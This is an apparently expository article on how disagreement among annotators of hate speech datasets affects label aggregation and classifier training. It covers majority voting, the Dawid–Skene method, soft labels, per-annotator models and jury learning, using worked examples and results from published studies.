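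A unanimous vote doesn't guarantee broad agreement. Three randomly chosen annotators all agree 44% of the time on a post that 75% of people would call hateful, and 25% of the time on a post that divides people evenly. Some of the unanimous posts in any dataset with three votes per post are therefore borderline posts whose annotators happened to agree.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) also notes that majority labels may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a policy defines hate speech as an attack on a protected group. Annotator A thinks a post meets both conditions. B thinks it mentions a protected group but isn't an attack, and C thinks it is an attack but not on a protected group. By majority vote, the post is an attack and targets a protected group, but it isn't hate speech, because only A calls it that. Researchers who ask annotators several questions about each post have to decide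 whether to take the majority vote on each answer or on the final hate speech label.

### The Dawid–Skene method

Majority voting counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Their example was patient records, but the method works for any set of categories:

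1. Give each post its majority label as a first guess.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and calculate how often each annotator says "hateful" when a post is hateful and when it isn't. Also calculate the share of posts that are hateful.
3. Use these rates to work out the probability that each post is hateful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they settle.

Sinha and colleagues' version converts every probability to a definite label before the next iteration. It gave similar accuracy and ran up to about eight times faster.

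An example from Passonneau and Carpenter shows how step 3 can overturn a majority. Their example is about word meanings, but the numbers apply equally well to a dataset in which 20% of posts are hateful.

| Annotator | Says "hateful" when the post is hateful | Says "hateful" when it isn't | Vote on this post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Hateful |
| B | 65% | 30% | Hateful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Not hateful |

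The chance of drawing a hateful post and getting these three votes is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.010. For a harmless post, the chance is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 0.077. The probability that the post is hateful is therefore 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.077), or 11%, despite the 2–1 vote. This probability is low partly because hateful posts are rare. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, it would rise to 34%, and C would still be more likely to be right.

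The method does well when correct answers exist. In simulations with a mix of expert and mediocre annotators, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the method recovered the true label 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage was larger, 8.7 to 10.8 points, when annotators made different kinds of error on the two classes, because the method estimates a separate error rate for each class.

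Dawid–Skene counts a different threshold for hate speech as an error. Suppose 1,000 posts include 100 that are plainly hateful, 200 borderline and 700 harmless, and most annotators flag only the first 100. A strict annotator also flags the 200 borderline posts, while a careless one flags the first 100 and 200 others at random. Dawid–Skene gives both the same error rate, because each has flagged 200 of the 900 posts it treats as non-hateful. Their votes then carry the same weight, although the strict annotator's extra flags identify the borderline posts and the careless annotator's are random. If the policy covers borderline posts, the method has given less weight to the only annotator who applied it correctly.

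Passonneau and Carpenter defend the method by pointing out that it can still extract a good deal of information from a biased annotator. When a very strict annotator labels a post "not hateful", it almost certainly isn't hateful. This is an advantage over excluding people who often disagree with the majority. But the estimated "truth" still tends to follow the other annotators' threshold, and the method can't be used to check whether that threshold is right.

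Researchers can separate strict annotators from careless ones by showing them some posts twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives the example "You're being ridiculous", which one annotator labels offensive both times and another labels inoffensive both times. Both are consistent, so their disagreement reflects different thresholds. An annotator who is unsure whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is sarcastic may give it a different label the second time.

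Even a consistent annotator may not have a single error rate. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments, the share of comments that each annotator labeled "anti-immigrant" ranged from about 16% to 37%. The annotator with the highest rate was 40 points above the others on comments about welfare and economic competition, but within a few points of them on clear-cut comments. Dawid–Skene would average an annotator's error rates across topics, giving estimates that are too high for some topics and too low for others.

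Better aggregation may also make little difference to the trained classifier. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a method that tries to remove careless errors while keeping systematic differences between groups. The method improved classifiers of politeness, but for offensiveness, no aggregation method differed significantly from any other or from not aggregating at all.

### How a panel can outvote the targeted group

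Majority voting counts each annotator's vote equally, so people from a small group seldom decide a label, even on posts about their group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that this can hide the opinion that matters most. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, describe an example from their work in which seven people judge the statement "women should just stay in the kitchen". Four men find it inoffensive, while one man and two women find it offensive. The majority label is "not offensive", against the view of both women. If the seven had included four women who found it offensive, the label would have been "offensive" however the three men voted.

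The effect can be large when the group is a small part of the pool. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to the targeted group, and 80% of them would call a post hateful, compared with 30% of everyone else. Random panels of five would label the post hateful 24% of the time, and 59% of panels would include nobody from the group. Panels of five group members would label it hateful 94% of the time.

Real data give this concern some support. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well individual annotators agreed with the majority labels. In a sentiment dataset, the average kappa was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a significant difference (p = 0.03). They found no significant difference by gender or politics. The evidence for hate speech is indirect, and the racial gap is small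 compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). The kappas are also somewhat too high, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority.

Fleisig and colleagues built a program to estimate how offensive members of the targeted group would find a text. One part predicts which group the text is about. The other uses a person's demographics and survey answers, such as whether they consider toxic posts a problem, to predict how offensive that person would find the text on a scale from 0 to 4. They tested the program on the Kumar data, which has five annotators per text. Its predictions of the average rating from members of the targeted group were off by 0.59 points on average, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators.

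This could help find posts whose majority label needs a second look, as the researchers suggest. Replacing the labels with the predictions would be riskier. The program identified exactly the right groups for only 58 of 100 texts checked by hand. Fleisig and colleagues warn that it could attribute one opinion to a whole group, and say it is no substitute for recruiting more annotators from that group.

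It is also debatable whether the targeted group's opinion should decide the label. Fleisig and colleagues argue that its members bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience. This argument is persuasive for descriptive labels, but for prescriptive ones, experience may help annotators recognise an insult without giving them authority over what the rule covers. Group members also disagree with each other, as the low agreement on reclaimed slurs showed, so changing the people on a panel drawn only from the group can still reverse the label.

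### What a classifier learns from majority labels

Labels that a different panel would have reversed mostly average out in training, as other random errors do. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of similar posts, and 75% of people would call any given one hateful. If a different random panel of three people labels each post by majority vote, about 84% of the posts will be labeled "hateful". A classifier trained on them will learn to call such posts hateful, as most people would.

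Majority labels make opinion look less divided than it is. Suppose 75% of people would consider a certain kind of post hateful, and three randomly chosen annotators vote on each one. The majority would label about 84% of these posts hateful, so a classifier that learned the labels perfectly would give such posts an 84% probability of being hateful. With panels of five, the figure would be 90%. Moderators who read the score as the share of people who would object would overestimate the consensus.

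In the HateXplain corpus, Muhumuza and colleagues found that a classifier trained on majority labels chose the right label out of three for 80.1% of unanimous test posts but only 57.9% of contested ones. On posts where annotators split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", it was right 59.5% of the time, and its average confidence when wrong was 0.71. Classifiers are usually at least as confident when they are right, so its overall confidence on these posts was probably well above its accuracy.

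Training doesn't average out differences found throughout the annotator pool. Wich, Widmer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Abusive Language Datasets*, using comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that 4,053 crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They gave each annotator two scores. The "pessimistic" score is the share of comments the majority labelled "not an attack" that the annotator labelled an attack. The "optimistic" score is the share of comments the majority labelled an attack that the annotator did not. Dawid–Skene estimates the same two kinds of error.

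Wich and colleagues put annotators in a strict group if their pessimistic score was at least three times their optimistic score, in a lenient group if their optimistic score was at least three times their pessimistic score, and in a medium group otherwise. They then took comments that all three groups had labelled, gave each comment a majority label from each group, and trained a classifier on each group's labels. The table gives F1 for attacks, multiplied by 100.

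| Trained on | Tested on strict labels | Tested on medium labels | Tested on lenient labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict labels | 80.2 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Medium labels | 73.5 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
| Lenient labels | 64.3 | 74.4 | 87.5 |

The classifier trained on lenient labels lost 23 points when tested on strict ones. The comments were the same in every case, so the difference comes from who labelled them. Someone who hired only lenient annotators would get a classifier that scored 87.5 on its own test set, and would not see that stricter annotators would object to many of its decisions.

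Wich and colleagues conclude that the groups have different but coherent perspectives on abuse. The groups were almost certain to differ, since they were formed according to how people labelled. Their coherence has better support, because a classifier could not have scored 80 or more on labels assigned haphazardly. Lenient annotators tend to flag only blatant attacks, which are easier to recognise, so the lenient group's higher score doesn't mean that its judgements were better.

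### Training on unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 tweets

One way to avoid unreliable labels is to train only on posts that annotators agreed about. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, tested this with 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet as offensive or not. The definition of offensive included insults to individuals, so it was broader than hate speech. Annotators were unanimous on about 42% of the tweets (the paper gives 43%), and split 4–1 on 29% and 3–2 on 28%.

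These shares overstate how often people disagree about ordinary tweets, because the researchers deliberately included many tweets that a set of classifiers disagreed on. They estimated that annotators would be unanimous on 69% of the 400,000 tweets they started with and would split 3–2 on only 12%.

They then built training sets of 900 tweets for each level of agreement. Every set had equal numbers of tweets from the three topics, and half of the tweets were offensive, so differences in size or class balance could not affect the comparison. The table shows the F1 scores of BERT classifiers trained on these sets and on combinations of them, all tested on the same mixture of tweets.

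| Training tweets | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| Unanimous and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.728 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 |

Tweets on which annotators split 4–1 were almost as useful for training as unanimous ones. Those with a 3–2 split were much worse, and adding 900 of them to the unanimous tweets lowered the classifier's score slightly. A classifier trained only on an older, general dataset of abusive tweets scored 0.667, higher than one trained only on the 3–2 tweets.

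The 3–2 labels were still more informative than random ones. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced them with random labels, the score for that set fell from 0.639 to 0.505, and the score for all three sets together fell from 0.745 to 0.719.

The level of agreement in the test set mattered even more than in the training set.

| Training tweets | Tested on unanimous | Tested on 4–1 | Tested on 3–2 |
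|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| Unanimous | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

No classifier did much better than guessing (about 0.5) on tweets whose five annotators split 3–2. Training on these tweets didn't prepare a classifier for other 3–2 tweets any better than training on clearer ones did. A newer model might score higher on the clear tweets, but no model can reliably predict a label that depends on which five people voted.

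The researchers also collected five new labels for each of 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most entries had an F1 above 0.90. The new majority label differed from the official one for only 75 tweets (6.4%). Half of these changes were among the 113 tweets on which the new annotators split 3–2, so about a third of the labels in that group changed, compared with fewer than 4% of the others. Across 81 entries, the average F1 was 0.915 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 on 4–1 tweets and 0.656 on 3–2 tweets. About 76% of the tweets were unanimous, which helps explain the competition's high scores.

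Leonardelli and colleagues read through the 3–2 tweets to see why annotators had disagreed. Many tweets needed more context. "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!", for example, might be a joke between friends. Others expressed anger at nobody in particular ("Amen! Enough of this crap!") or asked rhetorical questions, including one about whether the police would have treated George Floyd the same way if he had been white. The researchers conclude that most splits came from differences in interpretation rather than poor work. This is plausible, because they had rejected the work of annotators who scored below 70% on tweets with known answers. But showing annotators the conversation around each tweet would probably have prevented some of these splits.

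### Minimum, maximum and mean rules

If the labels are ordered from harmless to most severe, researchers can also use a rule that deliberately favours lenient or strict annotators. The minimum rule gives a post the mildest label any annotator chose, and the maximum rule gives it the most severe. The mean rule gives it the average, rounded to the nearest label. If three annotators rate a post 0, 1 and 5, the minimum rule gives 0, the maximum rule gives 5 and the mean rule gives 2.

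With yes-or-no labels, the minimum rule requires a unanimous vote to call a post hateful, while the maximum rule requires only one vote. Suppose 30% of people would call a post hateful. Panels of three would label it hateful 3% of the time under the minimum rule, 22% of the time by majority vote and 66% of the time under the maximum rule. Choosing a rule therefore changes what counts as hateful, much as rewriting the definition would. The maximum rule also lets one careless annotator decide a label.

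Dehghan and colleagues compared these rules on 11,021 Turkish tweets about topics such as refugees, Greece and LGBTQ+ people. Three annotators labelled each tweet as "no hate speech" or as one or more of five kinds of hate speech, from discriminatory statements to threats. The researchers applied the minimum, maximum and mean rules only to break ties between the labels with the most votes, which is a narrower use than the general definitions suggest.

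Three annotators could tie on a yes-or-no question because Dehghan and colleagues' formula for the two-class version counts every kind of hate speech that an annotator ticked as a separate vote. If one annotator ticks "discrimination" and "insult" while the other two tick "no hate speech", the result is a 2–2 tie. If the first annotator also ticked a third kind, "hateful" would win 3–2, even though two of the three annotators saw no hate speech.

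The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for the two-class version. The first test set contains only unanimous tweets, and the wider one also contains contested tweets with a clear majority label.

| Training tweets | Unanimous test tweets | Wider test set |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| All with a clear majority | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| All, ties broken by the minimum rule | 90.6 | 82.2 |
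| All, ties broken by the maximum rule | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| All, ties broken at random | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Comparisons down a column are fair only if every classifier was tested on the same tweets. The published accuracies are consistent with this, since they could all come from one set of about 710 unanimous tweets and a wider set of about 2,022. Differences across a row depend on both the classifier's ability and the difficulty of the tweets.

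The classifier trained only on unanimous tweets did well on unanimous test tweets, but its accuracy was nearly 15 points lower on the wider set. Adding contested tweets to the training data lowered accuracy by 3 points on the unanimous test tweets and raised it by 10 on the wider set. If the wider set includes all the unanimous test tweets, the published accuracies imply that the first classifier labeled about 65% of the contested tweets correctly and the second about 80%.

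The two studies tested different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Leonardelli and colleagues'. Leonardelli and colleagues compared training sets of the same size and class balance. Dehghan and colleagues simply removed the contested tweets, which left their smallest training set. It consisted mostly of tweets without hate speech, because annotators agreed on those most often. The Turkish classifier may have done worse because it was trained on too few hateful tweets, not because the contested ones were missing. The contested Turkish tweets were probably also clearer on average than the 3–2 tweets in Leonardelli and colleagues' study.

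The minimum and mean rules gave identical scores, which would happen if ties (a mean of 0.5) were always rounded down to "no hate speech". The minimum rule did best on the unanimous tweets, and the maximum rule did slightly better on the wider set. This makes sense because a more lenient classifier raises fewer false alarms on a mostly harmless test set.

Dehghan and colleagues conclude that contested tweets can improve a classifier if researchers choose the right rule. The gain from including tweets with a clear majority is convincing, but the differences between tie-breaking rules are much less so. In another version, each annotator's vote counted once, however many kinds of hate speech they ticked. That should leave hardly any two-class ties, so the minimum and maximum rules should produce nearly the same training labels, but their scores on the wider set were 81.7 and 84.1. If ties were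 that rare, most of this 2.4-point gap is chance, and the 1.4-point gap between the two rules in the table could be too.

The annotators also rated each tweet's strength of hate from 0 to 10. A model that predicted the average strength scored 89.6 when trained and tested only on tweets where annotators agreed whether there was any hate, and 78.4 when trained and tested on all tweets. Adding contested tweets to the training data made hardly any difference and does not explain the lower score, since the model trained only on agreed tweets scored 77.9 on the same test set of all tweets.

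These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the researchers defined the labels differently. They counted a tweet as hateful if its average strength was above 0.5. With three annotators, ratings of 2, 0 and 0 average 0.67, so a single mild rating could outweigh two ratings of no hate. This is closer to the maximum rule than to a majority vote. A classifier trained directly on the resulting yes-or-no labels scored 77.1, slightly below the 78.4 of the model trained on the strength ratings, which suggests the ratings contain some extra information.

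### When to discard, keep or relabel contested posts

How researchers handle a post that annotators disagree on should depend on why they disagree. If one annotator was careless, researchers can discard that annotator's votes and keep the post. If context was missing or a rule was unclear, they should supply the context or fix the rule, then have the post relabelled. If the policy gives a clear answer, someone who knows it well can settle the label.

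More votes help when opinion leans one way but the panel is small. With yes-or-no labels, researchers can save money by collecting three votes per post and adding two more only where the first three split 2–1. This produces the same majority labels as five votes on every post, because two extra votes can't overturn a 3–0 result. If 10% of posts split, it takes an average of 3.2 votes per post instead of 5. The method doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share, and people may simply disagree about a post that still splits 3–2.

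Discarding these close splits from the training data is reasonable if there are plenty of clearer examples of both classes. Leonardelli and colleagues' results suggest that the classifier will perform no worse and may improve slightly. Posts that split 4–1 are worth keeping. A 2–1 split is harder to interpret because the post could be one that nearly everyone agrees on or one that divides people evenly. The Turkish results support keeping such posts.

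Discarding every contested post is usually a bad idea because it removes a far larger share of one class than of the other. Leonardelli and colleagues estimate that it would remove about 70% of the offensive tweets in their set of 400,000, but only 26% of the rest. The remaining offensive tweets would be the most blatant, so a classifier trained on them would have little chance to learn where the boundary lies.

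None of this justifies removing contested posts from the test set, since the classifier will have to classify such posts once a platform uses it. If researchers report results separately for each level of annotator agreement, readers can see how much of a high score comes from easy posts. This requires keeping the original votes, which also lets later users apply a different rule for combining them.

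## Training on individual labels instead of the majority

If a dataset keeps every annotator's vote, researchers can train a classifier on the individual votes. Suppose annotators A and B call a post hateful and C does not. Majority voting records only "hateful". Soft-label training also gives the classifier the two-to-one split, and a per-annotator model is trained on who cast which vote. Jury learning also lets the user decide whose predicted votes count.

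### Soft labels

During training, a program adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the classifier's outputs move away from their targets. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If q is the probability the classifier gives to "hateful" and p is the target, then

loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

A majority label sets p to 1 for the example post, so the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1. A soft label sets p to 2/3, so the loss is lowest when q is also 2/3.

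| Classifier's output (q) | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label | KL divergence from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.40 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common loss:

KL = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy possible for these votes, here 0.64. The classifier can't change that minimum, so training with either loss has the same effect.

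Researchers can also treat each of the three votes as a separate training example. Averaging the loss over "hateful", "hateful" and "not hateful" gives the same formula as soft labels, so the two approaches should produce similar classifiers when every post has the same number of votes. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) found that these two simple methods often did best. The 2026 journal version compares 14 training methods on six datasets.

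Soft labels don't exaggerate consensus the way majority labels do, because across many similar posts they average out to the share of people who would call such posts hateful. A single soft label based on three yes-or-no votes is still a rough estimate, because it can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

Training on soft labels improves the predicted probabilities more than accuracy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares otherwise identical classifiers trained on majority and soft labels for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and recognising ambiguous photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and made no significant difference on the other two. On all three tasks, they brought the predicted probabilities closer to the annotators' votes. The paper reports an average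 reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but in its results only the photographs show a reduction that large. The reductions were 13% for sentences and 16% for politeness, so the average is about 20%.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), which studies images, separates the benefit of soft labels from that of collecting better labels. On the more ambiguous of its two datasets, accuracy was 4.0 to 7.1 points higher with soft labels than with new majority labels.

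*Multilingual Hate Speech Modeling by Leveraging Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (Grigor, Evkoski and Kralj Novak, 2024) compared a classifier trained on both annotators' labels with one trained without contested posts, those the annotators labeled differently. In English, Italian and Slovenian, the two classifiers agreed with annotators about equally well (alphas of 0.55 to 0.58), and about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The classifier trained on both labels was better at finding violent posts in all three languages, but it had 2.6 times as many training examples. A third classifier, trained on data that included contested posts twice and agreed ones once, had the lowest alpha in every language.

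### What a probability of 0.67 can mean

A classifier's output of 0.67 may be a prediction that two thirds of people would call the post hateful. Training on soft labels teaches a classifier to predict this share, and researchers can check the prediction by collecting more votes on the same post.

A classifier can also output 0.67 when nobody disagrees. This can happen with a code word it has rarely seen, if two thirds of the posts containing the word are attacks that everyone would call hateful and the rest are harmless posts that nobody would. A classifier that can't tell them apart will give each one 0.67, whether it learned from soft labels or majority labels. More examples of the code word could move these outputs towards 0 and 1, but no amount of training data will do that for a post that people disagree about.

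Moderators may also read 0.67 as a severity score and conclude that the post is fairly hateful, but vote shares are a poor measure of severity. Under a broad policy, annotators might all label both a mild stereotype and a call for genocide as hate speech, giving both a soft label of 1. In the threshold model used earlier, a post that two thirds of annotators call hateful has a severity of about 5.6 out of 10, and one that nearly all of them call hateful could be anywhere from 9 upwards. To review the worst posts first, a platform needs severity ratings.

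### One output per annotator

A soft label doesn't record who disagreed. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of tweets about Brexit and immigration labelled by three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants labelled the tweet hateful and the others didn't. The soft label for all of these tweets is 0.5, the same as it would be if the groups' labels were swapped.

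A per-annotator model can learn it. The best-known design comes from *Dealing with Disagreements*. An encoder, in this case BERT, turns the post into a list of numbers, h. Each annotator j then has a separate output layer, often called a head, with its own weights W and b:

qⱼ = softmax(Wⱼh + bⱼ)

Softmax converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss adds up the errors for the annotators who labelled the post. Writing q(A) for the probability that annotator A says "hateful", the loss for the example post is

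loss = −ln q(A) − ln q(B) − ln[1 − q(C)]

This loss falls to zero if the model predicts all three votes correctly, whereas the soft-label loss can't fall below 0.64. Heads for annotators who didn't label the post don't affect its loss. All the heads share one encoder, so each still benefits from posts that its annotator never saw.

The original test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 annotators who averaged about 4,800 posts each. To compare the model with an ordinary classifier, the researchers took a majority vote of its 18 predictions. The scores below measure how well predictions matched the majority label, multiplied by 100.

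| Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| Individual labels, with a separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
| Individual labels, with a shared encoder and separate heads | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The gain of about two points is statistically significant but fragile. A close variant that predicted all 18 labels from one shared output layer scored 56.9, slightly below the ordinary classifier. The better-scoring model also flagged fewer posts. The reported error counts imply that it raised about 890 fewer false alarms than the ordinary classifier but missed about 290 more hateful posts. Raising the ordinary classifier's cut-off for flagging might have had a similar effect, but the study didn't test that.

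Separate heads can also help distinguish divided opinion from missing information. If 12 of the 18 heads give probabilities near 1 and six give probabilities near 0, the model predicts a split. If all 18 give about 0.67, the model predicts no difference between the annotators but is uncertain which label they would choose. The average is about 0.67 in both cases.

*Dealing with Disagreements* measures the split as the variance of the heads' votes, which is the number of "hateful" votes times the number of "not hateful" votes, divided by the square of the total. The variance is 0.22 for a 12–6 split and can't exceed 0.25. It averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't, so a platform could send high-variance posts to human moderators. However, a simpler classifier trained directly to predict disagreement predicted the annotators' disagreement about as well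 (a correlation of 0.47). Researchers who only want to find contested posts may therefore not need to know which annotator gave which label.

The method works less well when annotators have labelled few posts. In a second test, on emotions in Reddit comments, the per-annotator model beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. Of the 82 annotators, 29 had labelled fewer than 1,000 training comments, and some had no positive examples of an emotion. Without those 29 people, the model did better on four of the six, though most differences were within normal variation between runs. For large pools of annotators, the researchers suggest one head for each cluster of people who tend to agree, an approach that *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up.

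### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, start from the observation that averaging everyone's predicted vote is itself a choice about whose opinion counts. Their system lets the user make that choice openly, in four steps:

1. The user fills 12 jury seats by specifying characteristics, such as six women and six men.
2. The system randomly picks annotators from the dataset who fit the seats, and predicts how each would rate the post.
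3. It averages the 12 predicted ratings, or takes a majority vote if the labels are yes or no.
4. It repeats this with many other juries that fit the same description and reports the median result.

On the example post, suppose the slur in it is one that the targeted group has reclaimed. The group makes up 20% of the annotators, and the model predicts that 20% of its members and 78% of everyone else would call the post hateful. If s is the share of seats reserved for the group, the expected share of "hateful" votes is

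0.20 × s + 0.78 × (1 − s)

This is about 0.67 if seats are in proportion to the pool, 0.49 if the group has half the seats, and 0.20 if it has all of them. The predicted opinions are the same in each case, so the verdict changes only because the user chose a different jury.

The output also includes the share of sampled juries that reach the verdict, which is easy to confuse with the share of votes within a jury. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, 67% of one jury votes "toxic", but 85% of the sampled juries reach that verdict. Such a gap is normal, since if two thirds of a pool would vote "hateful", about 82% of randomly chosen juries of 12 will have a clear majority for it. The 85% describes how stable the verdict is and doesn't mean that 85% of people object to the post.

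To predict an individual's rating, the system combines the text with what it has learned about that annotator and their demographic groups. Gordon and colleagues tested it on the Kumar data, in which 17,280 people rated comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that makes one prediction per comment. A version that knew only people's groups was off by 0.81, so individual information helped more than demographics. Some of that information may just be how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a simple correction for each annotator's strictness helps a great deal, but they didn't include one in the comparison.

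They also tested how well each model predicted the average rating of a ten-person panel, using 550 panels. The jury model was off by 0.27 points and the ordinary classifier by 0.41. The jury model did better partly because it was given the identities of the ten people who had rated each comment, which aren't available for a new post.

Finally, they asked 18 content moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset and changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. That is enough to matter in practice, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better, which depends on whose opinion should count. Someone could also pick a jury to get the verdict they want. The system even has a function that finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, though it is intended to show users how much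 a verdict depends on who is on the jury.

### Results from shared tasks

In the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, teams compete on the same data to predict how annotators' votes divide. The top two systems in the 2023 contest, which covered hate speech and other abuse, trained on soft labels, but some of the worst apparently did too. Two teams used the design with one head per annotator. On the Brexit tweets, their cross-entropy was 0.76 and 2.99, where lower is better. The best system scored 0.24, and always predicting the most common label scored 2.72. The details of a system evidently mattered at least as much as the general method.

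The next contest had no hate-speech data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, asked teams to predict soft labels and individual annotators' labels for sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inferences between sentences. The two best teams overall gave large language models examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The third used a BERT-based model that took the text and the annotator as inputs, and it was the best at predicting individuals' labels on the two smallest datasets, which had four annotators each. All three teams predicted individual votes and then added them up to get soft labels, which is some evidence that modelling individuals helps to predict the overall split.

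Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder when there were many annotators. On the irony data, with 506 annotators, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label. No other system was significantly better than that baseline. The winning team found that examples of a person's labels helped greatly and demographics hardly at all, although another team's smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't test how well the systems predict labels from new annotators.

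### Three classifiers trained on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues compared three BERT classifiers trained on the HateXplain corpus, where about half the posts are contested. The first was trained on majority labels, the second on soft labels with KL loss, and the third with a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They averaged the probabilities from all 106 heads to get the third classifier's predictions, and scored all three classifiers against the majority label.

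| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Contested posts labelled "hate speech" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Contested posts labelled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Borderline posts (votes for "hate speech" and "offensive" only) | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
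| Average confidence in wrong predictions on borderline posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on any kind of contested post. The per-annotator model was the best of the three on unanimous posts and the worst on contested ones, but its wrong predictions on borderline posts were much less confident.

This classifier's low score on contested posts comes from the "offensive" label. It seems to have largely stopped predicting that label, which roughly halved its accuracy on posts labelled "offensive" and raised its accuracy on the other two labels. For contested posts labelled "normal", the published figures imply an accuracy of about 71%, compared with 57% for the other two classifiers.

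### Whether better training could fix the problem

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can solve the problem and that researchers must instead change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. Their experiment doesn't rule out a training solution, mainly because of how they scored the classifiers.

Suppose 55% of annotators would call a post offensive and 45% would call it hate speech, and a classifier predicts exactly those shares. Its top label is "offensive". If the three people who labeled the post voted 2–1 for "hate speech", the classifier's prediction counts as an error even though its shares are exactly right. This will happen for 45% of such posts that split 2–1.

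Even a forecaster that knew exactly what share of annotators would call each post hateful, and always predicted the more popular label, would therefore do much worse on contested posts. If the shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and three random annotators label each post, half the posts will be contested, much as in HateXplain. The forecaster will match the majority label on 94% of unanimous posts but only 69% of contested ones. This 25-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap for the majority-label and soft-label classifiers. HateXplain has three labels instead of two, so its ceiling isn't 69%, but the example shows that a large gap doesn't prove a training method has failed. The real classifiers' 54% to 58% on contested posts may still leave some room for improvement.

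The test of the per-annotator model has further weaknesses. Averaging the heads merges the votes again, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, so a minority opinion that individual heads have learned can disappear from the final prediction. They attribute this averaging to *Dealing with Disagreements*, but that study took a majority vote of the heads. Although a majority vote merges the opinions too, the study also compared each head's predictions with its own annotator's labels, which tests more directly whether a model has learned individual perspectives.

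Many of the heads also had little training data. An annotator with 50 posts would have seen only about 14 with the majority label "offensive", yet each head has more than 2,000 adjustable weights. This shortage may explain why the model rarely predicted that label and why its confidence was lower, since averaging many poorly trained heads tends to produce probabilities that don't strongly favour any label. Muhumuza and colleagues call the model "appropriately uncertain", but its confidence on errors isn't enough to establish this. If its confidence was equally low on correct predictions, moderators couldn't use it to find mistakes.

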